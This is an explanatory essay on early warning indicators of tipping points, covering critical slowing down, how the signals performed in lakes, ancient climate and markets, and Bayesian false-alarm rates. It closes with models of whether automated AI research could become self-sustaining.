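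Observers can also miss a warning by measuring the wrong quantity. Boettiger and colleagues describe another model, of juveniles, adults and their predators, in which, as a fold approached, the indicators rose only when the shocks hit the juveniles alone, and then only in the juvenile numbers. Someone counting adults would have had no warning of the collapse.

A large system can also change because one small part of it does. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until an ice crystal forms somewhere and spreads. Physicists call freezing a first-order phase transition because the change is abrupt. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) points out that many critical transitions resemble this kind, whereas critical slowing down is a feature of second-order transitions, in which the change is continuous. In some models of dryland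 vegetation, once rainfall falls below a certain level, one bare patch can spread until the whole landscape is desert. That level may be far from the point at which any single location would tip on its own, so the landscape can change without slowing down first.

### Critical speeding up

A valley can become less safe by getting narrower as well as by getting shallower. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, study a valley that narrows while keeping its depth. Halving the width makes the sides steeper and multiplies the return rate by four. In the earlier example, k would rise from 2 to 8, the variance would fall to a quarter, and autocorrelation at a step of 0.5 would drop from 0.37 to 0.02. The average wait before a random shock carries the system out would also fall to a quarter, because the edge is closer. An analyst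 looking for slowing down would miss this and conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

Titus and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated species that was losing territory to a competitor and would die out if its numbers fell below a threshold. As the territory shrank, the normal population and the threshold moved closer together. Variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and all 5,000 simulated populations had collapsed by time 871. But falling indicators are not a dependable warning either. If the valley deepens as it narrows, the system may be safer. If it becomes shallower as it narrows, the two effects can cancel and leave the indicators flat. Titus and colleagues conclude that the indicators mean little without a good model of how the valley can change.

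r/place, a social experiment on Reddit, provides more examples of transitions than any ecosystem. Millions of people draw on a shared canvas one pixel at a time, and groups try to overwrite each other's pictures. In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) trained a program on thousands of pictures to predict when one was about to be replaced. Both slowing down and speeding up contributed to its predictions. The program detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent, and clearly outperformed the standard indicators.

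Falmagne and colleagues had defined a transition partly as a large change relative to the preceding hours, so changes after calm periods were more likely to qualify. An early version of the program learned this shortcut and used the calm itself as a predictor. The researchers had to exclude the more turbulent moments from the data to remove this effect. A system that learns from past transitions needs many examples, and few fields have thousands of them.

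### Slowing down with no jump ahead

The indicators can also rise when nothing abrupt is coming. Consider

dx/dt = p − x³ − 0.2x

This system has exactly one equilibrium for every value of p, and reversing p always reverses the change. As p rises from −1.2 to 0, the equilibrium moves from −1 to 0 and the return rate, 3x² + 0.2, falls from 3.2 to 0.2. For small shocks, the variance grows sixteenfold and autocorrelation at a step of 0.5 rises from 0.20 to 0.90, which would look like a severe warning. As p continues to 1.2, both indicators return to their starting values and the equilibrium moves smoothly to 1.

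Slow recovery still shows here that the system has become sensitive to its driver, which may or may not end in a jump. A small change in p moves the equilibrium by 1/k times as much, so the state shifts 5 units per unit of p when k is 0.2, but only 0.31 when k is 3.2. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazing model by Sonia Kéfi and others that behaves the same way. They warn that its rising indicators may be indistinguishable from those of a system heading for a fold.

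Some changes that involve a loss of stability are gradual too. In a Hopf bifurcation, the oscillations can start small and grow. In one experiment, researchers cut the food supply of water fleas until the population died out, and several indicators rose beforehand. The equilibrium population shrinks continuously to zero in such a case, so the researchers could see the decline by counting the animals. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* therefore limits use of the signals to the kinds of shift that slowing down precedes. Whether AI progress meets this condition depends on it having an equilibrium that could weaken.

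| Type of transition | Signal in the record | What the absence of that signal proves |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approach to a fold, with small shocks | Variance and autocorrelation rise | A fold is probably not close, if the data are good enough to have shown the rise |
| Flickering between two states | Two peaks and rising variance; autocorrelation and skewness may rise or fall | Shocks have not been reaching another state, though one may exist |
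| Noise-induced jump | None beforehand; a brief rise during the jump | Nothing about when a jump will come |
| Rate-induced tipping | Variance and autocorrelation rise late, or not at all if the driver speeds up abruptly | Little; the driver's speed is more informative |
| Narrowing valley | Variance and autocorrelation fall | Little, because a valley that is also getting shallower can cancel the fall |
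| Shift in a chaotic system, or one spreading from a single place | Varies with the system; sometimes none | Nothing, unless a tested model predicts a signal |
| Smooth, reversible change | Variance and autocorrelation may rise and then fall | The system is probably not very sensitive to its driver at present |

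## How the signals have performed in lakes, climate and markets

Researchers know whether a tipping point lies ahead in a simulation because they wrote its equations, but nobody knows this for a real lake or stock market. Some researchers have therefore tested the indicators by pushing a real system towards collapse, and others by going back through old records that contain an abrupt change. Both approaches produced encouraging results at first, but the results became much weaker once researchers also counted false alarms.

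### Systems that researchers pushed

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) set out to slowly tip Peter Lake's food web from dominance by small, plankton-eating fish to dominance by largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The lake had only 39 adult bass at the start. They added 12 in the summer of 2008 and 30 more in two batches the following summer. They left a neighbouring lake, where bass already dominated, unchanged. If the indicators had risen in both lakes, the weather would have been the likely cause.

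The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held roughly 1,300 young bass. The small fish gathered in shoals, then dwindled. Larger water fleas replaced smaller ones, and the amount of algae fluctuated strongly. By August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton.

Carpenter and colleagues computed the indicators from daily chlorophyll readings, using a 28-day window. In July 2009 the return rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and lag-1 autocorrelation came close to 1. Variance was well above the neighbouring lake's for most of that year. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

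The researchers chose Peter Lake in advance and caused the change themselves, so the result does not come from picking a lake already known to have collapsed. The indicators rose after the fish and plankton had begun reorganising but before the shift was complete, so the length of the warning depends on which moment counts as the transition. The experiment also did not test whether acting on the warning could have reversed the change.

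Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment to give themselves the best chance of detecting the signals, by pushing the lake slowly, sampling it frequently and comparing it with an undisturbed lake. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* presents the result as a validated warning system, though one that needs intense and continuous monitoring. One manipulated lake and one neighbour seem too little evidence to call the system "validated".

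A laboratory allows more repetition. In the water flea experiment mentioned earlier, all four indicators gave evidence of the approaching collapse, as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, beforehand (Drake and Griffen, 2010, *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*). Two indices that combined several indicators did better than single indicators.

Drake and Griffen also kept reference populations whose conditions did not deteriorate. Without these for comparison, fluctuations left over from before the decline made the signals harder to read. They concluded that a warning needs reliable baseline data from before conditions start to worsen. The global climate and national economies have no untouched copy to compare with, and the baseline period may already be over.

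### Eight ancient climate shifts

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues looked for slowing down before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, including the arrival of ice caps about 34 million years ago, the ends of four ice ages, and North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago. Sediments and ice cores preserve a rough record of each change, and the researchers applied the usual sliding-window procedure to the part before the shift.

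Autocorrelation rose before all eight abrupt climate shifts. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a series that always rises, ranged from 0.17 to 0.83. The same method also detected a rise in three climate models driven across a known threshold.

They then checked how often random series with similar characteristics would show such a rise. In the three records with more than 450 data points, the rise was unlikely to be due to chance. In four of the others, including North Africa, the trend "may well have arisen by chance". The North African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart.

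If all eight trends were due to chance, the probability of a combined result at least this strong would be about 0.003. Rejecting that hypothesis means only that at least one trend is real, and the three long records could be enough to produce the result by themselves.

One of these long records covers the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that ended in a sudden warming around 11,500 years ago. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) re-examined three records from the end of the last ice age, varying the detrending, the window and the measure of memory, and found robust slowing down before this warming. The evidence for slowing down in the ancient climate is therefore fairly good for a few well-recorded events but much weaker for the full set of eight.

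### What the successes leave out

Dakos and colleagues did not choose their eight records based on the results, but every record contained an abrupt shift. The study therefore could not show how often autocorrelation rises when no shift follows. Boettiger and Hastings argue in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that false alarms have gone largely unexamined because researchers usually test signals on systems known to be approaching a transition.

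Simulations of systems that tip by chance showed that selecting records because they contain a shift can also create the apparent signal. This criticism doesn't apply to Peter Lake, because researchers caused its shift. It could apply to the ancient climate records, since a jump caused by chance would have entered the collection just as easily as one caused by a fold bifurcation.

Boettiger and Hastings's other criticism concerns short records. They took three series: 40 observations of a simulated population heading for collapse, 16 observations of one of Drake and Griffen's water flea populations, and 121 observations before the end of one ice age from the data that Dakos and colleagues had used. They fitted two models to each series, one of a stable system and the other of a system moving steadily towards a fold. They then simulated 500 series from each fitted model and calculated how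 consistently the variance rose in each simulated series.

Tau spread across almost its whole range in both the stable and the collapsing series, and the two groups overlapped heavily. If the indicator worked, tau would be near zero in the stable series and near 1 in the others. Boettiger and Hastings also compared detection rates with the alarm set to go off for 5 per cent of stable series. The alarm detected 25 per cent of the collapsing series based on the simulated population, 5.0 per cent of those based on the water fleas and 5.4 per cent of those based on the ice age. The last two rates are about what an alarm going off at random 5 per cent of the time would achieve.

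These conditions favoured the indicator, because the artificial collapses came from a model with the kind of tipping point it assumes, and Boettiger and Hastings had picked the water flea population because its variance visibly rose. A rise that looks convincing on a chart can therefore be common in stable systems.

The sliding window causes part of the problem because it wastes information. Boettiger and Hastings also compared directly how well the two models fitted each series. At the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this detected 61, 34 and 100 per cent of the collapsing series. The 100 per cent result for the ice age shows that data from the two fitted models are easy to tell apart. It does not show that the ice age ended at a fold, because both models could be wrong. The method gains statistical power by assuming a specific model of the system.

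### Tests on ordinary lake records

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review by Roberto Alvarez-Martinez and Pedro Miramontes, shallow lakes have the strongest theoretical case for critical slowing down of any ecosystem. But Gsell and colleagues (2016) got mixed results when they tested four common indicators on five freshwater systems with known abrupt shifts. Some indicators rose several years before the shift, but their reliability varied and they seldom agreed with one another. Choosing a suitable variable to monitor also required knowing what had driven the shift in each system.

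*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) included stable records, which earlier tests had lacked. It used long-term plankton counts from nine lakes in several parts of the world, not all of them shallow. Sampling in Lake Zurich went down to 135 metres.

The researchers first identified which changes could have been critical transitions. A change qualified only if the total amount of plankton jumped both at some date and at some level of the environmental conditions, which they summarised from temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. The plankton also had to have two typical levels and show some sign of hysteresis. They tested the algae and the tiny animals in each lake separately, and four of the 18 cases qualified.

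A reader of earlier research would have guessed a different four. Lake Mendota has a published regime shift, but neither its algae nor its animals met the criteria. The animals in Lake Monona did, although O'Brien and colleagues knew of no published regime shift there. In Lake Washington, the algae met the criteria, while the animals changed abruptly in some other way. The researchers call these classifications a best guess because field data alone cannot establish the mechanism.

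They then tested the indicators on 44 series with a critical transition and 242 without. The series were 9 to 30 years long, with a median of 17. For each method, they used whichever treatment of trends and seasons gave the best results on the lakes that tipped, so the detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

The best general method combined several plankton series and added new observations to a growing window. It was right 59 per cent of the time with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data. Even the yearly figure had a 95 per cent range of 47 to 87 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The traditional approach, a sliding window on one series at a time, was right only 29 per cent of the time on yearly data.

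The most reliable single indicator was based on the pattern of change, shared across several plankton series, that had the strongest autocorrelation. In monthly data, it detected 62 per cent of the transitions and gave false alarms in 51 per cent of the cases without one. In yearly data, it detected 70 per cent, with 48 per cent false alarms.

These results do not refute the theory of critical slowing down. O'Brien and colleagues applied the indicators without first working out which species should slow down, and species in the same lake can behave differently. Their approach fairly tests whether the signals are generic, meaning usable without a model of the system. A manager with a good model might do better, but would be relying on the model as well as the signals.

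### Detectors that learn from examples

With machine learning, researchers can avoid choosing an indicator by hand. They train a neural network on many simulated series, some of which are heading for a tipping point, and the network learns which patterns distinguish these from the rest. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report that such networks can detect patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. But a network may learn features of its training examples that do not occur in a new system.

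O'Brien and colleagues tested a network called EWSNet on the same lakes. Its results depended heavily on whether its training data had been rescaled. Without rescaling, EWSNet detected 92 per cent of transitions in monthly data but raised false alarms in 80 per cent of series without a transition. In yearly data, it detected 88 per cent of transitions and raised false alarms in 94 per cent of series without one. With rescaling, it detected 8 per cent of the yearly transitions and its false alarm rate fell to 3 per cent.

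EWSNet's developers advise training it further on data that resemble the system being studied. O'Brien and colleagues did not, partly to test how well it transferred without that training and partly because suitable data for each lake would have been hard to produce. They also ask whether a network would add anything once someone had built a model good enough to generate those data.

The program that Falmagne and colleagues built for r/place performed far better, but it learned from thousands of transitions on the same canvas, and no such data exist for a system that has never tipped.

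Hand-made indicators have trouble transferring too. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, studied a model driven by a slow seasonal cycle:

dx/dt = x − x³/3 + D·cos(ωt)

Here D is the strength of the seasonal push and ω sets its frequency. When D is well above 2/3, the system jumps from one valley to the other and back every cycle. As D falls towards 2/3, the jumps eventually stop and the system stays in one valley. The healthy state is therefore a regular oscillation, with no single resting point.

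Measuring how much of a disturbance survives from one cycle to the next works poorly in this model. The system is pulled strongly towards its path for most of each slow cycle, so almost nothing survives, and random noise hides any change in the small fraction that does. Suerhoff and colleagues had more success computing variance and autocorrelation between jumps, and more still using the timing of the jumps.

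Their reasoning can be checked by hand. The seasonal push reaches the level needed for a jump when D·cos(ωt) equals 2/3, which happens arccos(2/(3D)) before the push peaks. At D = 1 this is 48 degrees, or about seven weeks in a yearly cycle. At D = 0.72 it is 22 degrees, or about three weeks. As D falls, the jumps come later in the season and their timing becomes more erratic. This warning is useful only to someone who knows that the system jumps and what drives it.

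### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of systems are approaching a tipping point, and that a detector raises the alarm for 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 systems, 50 are approaching a tipping point, and 40 of them trigger an alarm. So do 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17 per cent, are correct.

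An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of danger from 5 to 17 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3 per cent. If the detection rate stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 per cent to about 4 per cent for more than half of the alarms to be correct.

The next table repeats this calculation with rates measured by Boettiger and Hastings and by O'Brien and colleagues. The assumption that 5 per cent of systems are in danger stays the same.

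| Detector and data | Transitions detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Variance trend, simulated population | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| Variance trend, water fleas | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Comparison of fitted models, water fleas | 34% | 5% | 26% |
| Best single indicator, yearly lake data | 70% | 48% | 7% |
| EWSNet without rescaling, monthly lake data | 92% | 80% | 6% |
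| EWSNet with rescaling, yearly lake data | 8% | 3% | 12% |

An EWSNet alarm barely changes the odds of a collapse, although its 92 per cent detection rate looks like the best result in the table. An alarm from comparing fitted models is much stronger evidence of a collapse, but this method misses two thirds of the collapsing water flea populations.

Two independent alarms of the kind in the worked example would raise the probability of danger to 46 per cent. Variance and autocorrelation from the same record share the same random ups and downs, so alarms from that pair would raise it less. Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent checks, each with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate, a system in no danger has an 89 per cent chance of triggering at least one alarm.

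Whether a 17 per cent chance justifies action depends on how much the precaution costs compared with the collapse it would prevent. If it costs a tenth as much, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 10 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues similarly defend EWSNet for cases where missing a transition is worse than intervening needlessly. But a detector that goes off for 80 or 94 per cent of stable series is little more useful to a manager than a policy of always intervening.

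### Putting a date on an Atlantic collapse

The 5 per cent in the worked example is an assumption, and a system with only one history has no similar cases from which to estimate it. Global Tipping Points (2023), an international assessment, says that the signals can be used to warn of tipping only if there is independent evidence that the system can tip at all. That evidence could come from theory, models or ancient records. The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, meets this condition better than most systems, because many models of it have a tipping point.

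In 2023, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen went beyond a warning and estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse. Direct measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870 as a stand-in. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold at a steady pace, estimated how far it had already weakened, and extrapolated to the
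 date of collapse. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range from 2025 to 2095.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) replied in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. They questioned the assumption of a steady approach to a fold, the use of surface temperature to represent the circulation, and the quality of early temperature records, which have large gaps that later researchers filled in. When they included these uncertainties in the same kind of calculation, the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

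A range of six thousand years is too wide to be a forecast, but it does not show that the circulation is safe. The Ditlevsens' narrower range describes the uncertainty that remains if their assumptions hold, and Ben-Yami and colleagues showed how much of the precision came from those assumptions. Global Tipping Points similarly concludes that such indicators in general may show that a system is losing resilience but usually cannot show how far away the tipping point is.

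The assessment also describes two checks. More accurate satellite sensors tend to raise autocorrelation but lower variance, so indicators that move in opposite directions can reveal a change in the instruments. An analyst can also compute the indicators for the system's driver, such as the rainfall a forest depends on, as well as for the system. If the rainfall has become more variable or more persistent, the forest's record may simply reflect that.

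Slow systems can also pass a tipping point long before anyone notices. The Atlantic circulation would take decades to collapse, and the Amazon rainforest could take decades to die back even if the climate stopped changing. Records may also be too short. When Dakos and colleagues published their study of ancient shifts, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (2008) said the method could hardly judge whether the present climate as a whole was near a tipping point, because humans were changing it too quickly for a long enough record to accumulate. The institute considered the method more promising for some faster parts of the climate system.

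### Market crashes without slowing down

Financial markets have some of the best data of any system. Prices arrive daily or faster, with little measurement error, and the records cover many decades and several crashes. If crashes were critical transitions, critical slowing down should be easy to find in these records.

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for critical slowing down in three American and two European stock indices. Variance rose strongly before major crashes, but autocorrelation did not show the rise that slowing down would produce. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions, yet Rising Variability Could Signal Systemic Risk*.

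Larger shocks would produce this combination, because they raise variance without changing autocorrelation. Guttal and colleagues therefore suggest that markets crash when growing shocks push them out of a stable state that has not itself become less stable.

On this account, rising variance is still a sign of danger, but it cannot show when a jump will come. Markets can also become turbulent and then calm down without a crash, and Guttal and colleagues accept that rising variability can give false alarms.

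*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2019) examined the crash of October 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. It found evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but mixed results for the later crises. Crashes may have different mechanisms, in which case slowing down before one would not make it a reliable signal of the next. Four crises are also too few to settle the matter, and they were selected because a crisis had occurred. An investor would also need to know how often the same indicators rose when no crash followed.

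## Whether the AI research loop has an equilibrium that could weaken

AI capability keeps growing, so it has no level to return to after a disturbance. Its growth rate might have a usual value, though, and an observer could then check whether the rate is taking longer to return to that value after a spurt or a setback.

Whether progress is steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly. Elo is the logarithm of a measure of playing strength, so the programs have improved exponentially on that underlying measure. METR's time horizon has a different problem, because it would become infinite if a model completed every task of the relevant kind without error, even if the model still lacked other abilities.

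Economists often use algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an average growth rate of about 0.94 a year, where a rate of 1 means that A multiplies by 2.7 each year. They also estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in A adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index therefore behaves like a logarithm of A, and growth in A at a constant rate appears as a straight line.

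### Why progress might keep to a steady pace

Most economic models of the AI research loop start from an idea production function, which relates progress to the effort that goes into it:

g = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A, c is a constant, and E is research effort, which combines people, computing power and AI systems that do research. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

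In a model where ideas get harder to find, growth slows if research effort stays constant. If effort keeps growing, the growth rate has an equilibrium at which rising effort offsets rising difficulty. If a better research method suddenly doubles the growth rate, researchers reach the harder ideas sooner, and growth falls back towards that equilibrium. After a setback, difficulty rises more slowly while effort keeps growing, so growth recovers.

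The history of research offers some evidence for such an equilibrium. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues describe past algorithmic progress as smooth and steady. But a smooth record does not prove that anything pulls growth back to its usual rate, because growth would also look smooth if no large shock had hit it.

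### What happens as AI does more of the research

With AI added to the model, research effort grows at the rate n + φg, where n is growth from outside the loop, such as hiring and buying chips, and φg is AI's contribution. If φ is 0.8, each 1 per cent rise in A adds about 0.8 per cent to research effort. If φ is 1, effort rises in proportion to A, as it might if AI did all the research and more efficient models let a company run proportionally more AI researchers. The driver is φ, and the state variable is g.

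No published study appears to have calculated how quickly growth returns to its steady rate in this model. The calculation here is therefore a new one, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The production function implies that g itself grows at λ times the growth of effort, minus β times the growth of A. This gives

dg/dt = g(λn − (β − λφ)g)

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation of this form, but use it to estimate the returns to research from past data. To do this, they assume that growth is already steady, and they leave measurement away from the steady path to future work.

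Growth is steady when the bracket is zero, at

g = λn/(β − λφ)

For a small displacement y from that rate, the equation reduces to dy/dt = −λn·y. The return rate k is therefore λn, which does not depend on φ.

For example, take λ = β = 1 and n = 0.5 a year. With no contribution from AI, steady growth is 0.5 a year, so A multiplies by 1.6 annually. With φ = 0.8, steady growth is 2.5 a year and A multiplies by 12. Progress is five times as fast in the second case, but the return time, 1/k, is two years in both, so there is no critical slowing down.

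Raising φ has two effects on the return rate, and they cancel. AI's contribution offsets more of the growing difficulty, so a given excess of growth meets less resistance. In the example, β − λφ falls from 1 to 0.2. But steady growth also becomes five times as fast, rising from 0.5 to 2.5, so researchers run into harder ideas five times sooner. The return rate is β − λφ times the steady growth rate, so it stays at 0.5.

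The steady rate still disappears if φ rises far enough. This happens at φ = β/λ, which is 1/r, where r is the returns parameter λ/β. Unlike the valley near a fold, the steady growth rate does not meet a hilltop. It climbs without limit as φ approaches the threshold. The behaviour is easier to see in terms of u = 1/g, the time A takes to multiply by 2.7:

du/dt = β − λφ − λn·u

Below the threshold, u settles at a positive value. Above it, u falls to zero in a finite time, so g becomes infinite. Researchers generally take this finite-time singularity as the point where the equation stops describing anything real. The equation for u has only one equilibrium, so there is no hysteresis. Lowering φ again before the singularity would return growth to its earlier steady rate, although the gains in A would remain.

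Random shocks could produce a misleading signal. It seems reasonable to assume that they scale with growth, so that a lucky discovery adds 10 per cent to the growth rate whether growth is slow or fast. If σ is the size of the shocks relative to g, the variance of g is σ²g²/(2λn). With σ = 0.1, it rises 25-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.0625, as φ goes from 0 to 0.8. The variance rises only because growth does, and the fluctuations are still 10 per cent of the growth rate. Taking the logarithm of g removes the effect. The correlation between one quarter's growth and the next stays at 0.88 throughout.

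Slower recovery can also be a sign that AI progress is losing momentum, the opposite of what an observer fears. If companies hired and bought chips more slowly, so that n fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the return time would double to four years, autocorrelation would rise, and steady growth would halve.

The value of n is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that, each year, staff at leading AI companies grow two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If all of this growth came from outside the loop, n would be between about 0.7 and 1.2, and the return time would be roughly a year. But better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and staff. That part of the growth belongs in φ, so the true n is lower.

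This leaves one way for recovery to slow while growth looks unchanged. Suppose effort and A both grow at 1.1 a year. If all the growth in effort comes from outside, the return time is 11 months. If half depends on AI's own progress, n is 0.55, φ is 0.5, and the return time is 22 months. An observer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the growth rates alone. A shift from the first to the second would show up as critical slowing down, provided outside growth fell just enough to keep effort's total growth rate constant.

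The clearest exception is n = 0, when people and computing power stop growing altogether. The equation becomes

dg/dt = −(β − λφ)g²

Below the threshold, progress now fades, and no positive growth rate is steady. At a given growth rate g, the gap between a disturbed path and an undisturbed one closes at the rate 2(β − λφ)g. With g = 0.5 and λ = β = 1, that rate is 1 a year when φ is 0, 0.2 when φ is 0.8, and zero at the threshold. Recovery therefore slows as φ nears the threshold. But the change would also be visible in average growth, since growth would take two years to halve when φ is 0 and ten when φ is 0.8. Theorists often hold computing power roughly constant to isolate the effect of better software, but companies are currently expanding it very quickly.

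### How long the loop takes

The model so far has no delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on research, but in practice developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds, when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, to months for a better training process and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines.

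Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before that date and the gains add up without limit. A model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, meets both conditions. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But rounds that keep getting shorter are not always enough. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round.

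Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. For example, if each round raises A by 20 per cent, cutting the length of a round from a year to a month increases the exponential growth rate from 0.18 to 2.2 a year. This would be a regime change without a tipping point, because growth would move from one steady rate to another without an equilibrium disappearing.

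A minimum generation time does not always lead to a steady rate. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a fully automated loop in which each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. If the delay is three months, the AI systems doing research at any moment are those that existed three months earlier. Their ability is finite, so they can add only a finite amount of capability in the next three months, and the same is true of every later period. Capability therefore never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r.

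The delay rules out a singularity, but the growth rate still has no equilibrium when r is above 1, because the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r during every delay period. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a hundredfold improvement becomes ten-thousandfold after 6.4 months and hundred-millionfold after another 6.4. Li and colleagues add that their proof does not cover systems that also have an immediate feedback channel.

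Below the threshold, a delay brings back some critical slowing down. To see this, let AI's contribution to effort depend on growth a time D earlier. The steady rate g stays the same, but the return rate k now solves

k = g(β − λφ·exp(kD))

This is also a new calculation. The table uses λ = β = 1 and n = 0.5, with no delay and with a three-month delay.

| AI's contribution φ | Steady growth per year | Doubling time of A | Return time, no delay | Return time, three-month delay |
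|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 17 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 months | 2 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.95 | 10 | 25 days | 2 years | 6.8 years |

Without a delay, the two effects cancel because the whole loop speeds up along with growth. If there is a fixed delay, however, each trip round the loop takes the same time and passes on a fraction φ of a disturbance, so the disturbance lasts longer as φ approaches 1. Similarly, a disturbance in a nuclear chain reaction lasts longer as the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces approaches one.

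But the signal comes late. With a three-month delay, the return time doubles only when steady growth reaches almost nine times its original rate. Anyone measuring average growth would have noticed the change long before then. If AI also shortened the delay, recovery would slow even less.

### How close the loop may be to sustaining itself

The threshold is at φ = 1/r. Chan and colleagues report estimates of r that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would put the threshold between φ = 0.53 and 0.83. The 90 per cent intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1. If r is below 1, even fully automated research would not sustain its own acceleration.

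Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They calculate that after full automation, each doubling of A would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else holds research back.

They also explain why the estimates of r could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly during the period the data cover, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware, which would make r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias r in either direction.

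The estimated λ of 1.40 is a further reason for caution. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the growth rate by 2.6. Ord treats 1 as the upper limit for λ, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The estimate could be this far above 1 because it includes some of the effect of growing computing power.

Li and colleagues convert the first of the three intervals into a probability distribution to illustrate what the uncertainty means for timing, though they stress that this is not a forecast. The distribution gives a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1 and there is no deployment delay, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years. Values barely above 1 produce such slow acceleration that the average waiting time is infinite.

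Even if r were known exactly, the date would still be uncertain, because improvements arrive at random in their model. If each improvement doubles A and r is 1.386, the average time to the singularity is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. These multiples stay the same as the singularity approaches, so the forecast never becomes more precise relative to the time left.

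Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the AI research loop already sustains itself. They take the returns to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points, so the loop would sustain itself if each ECI point raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

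Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 per cent per ECI point, which is below the threshold. They use a survey, published with the model Claude Mythos Preview, in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be even lower.

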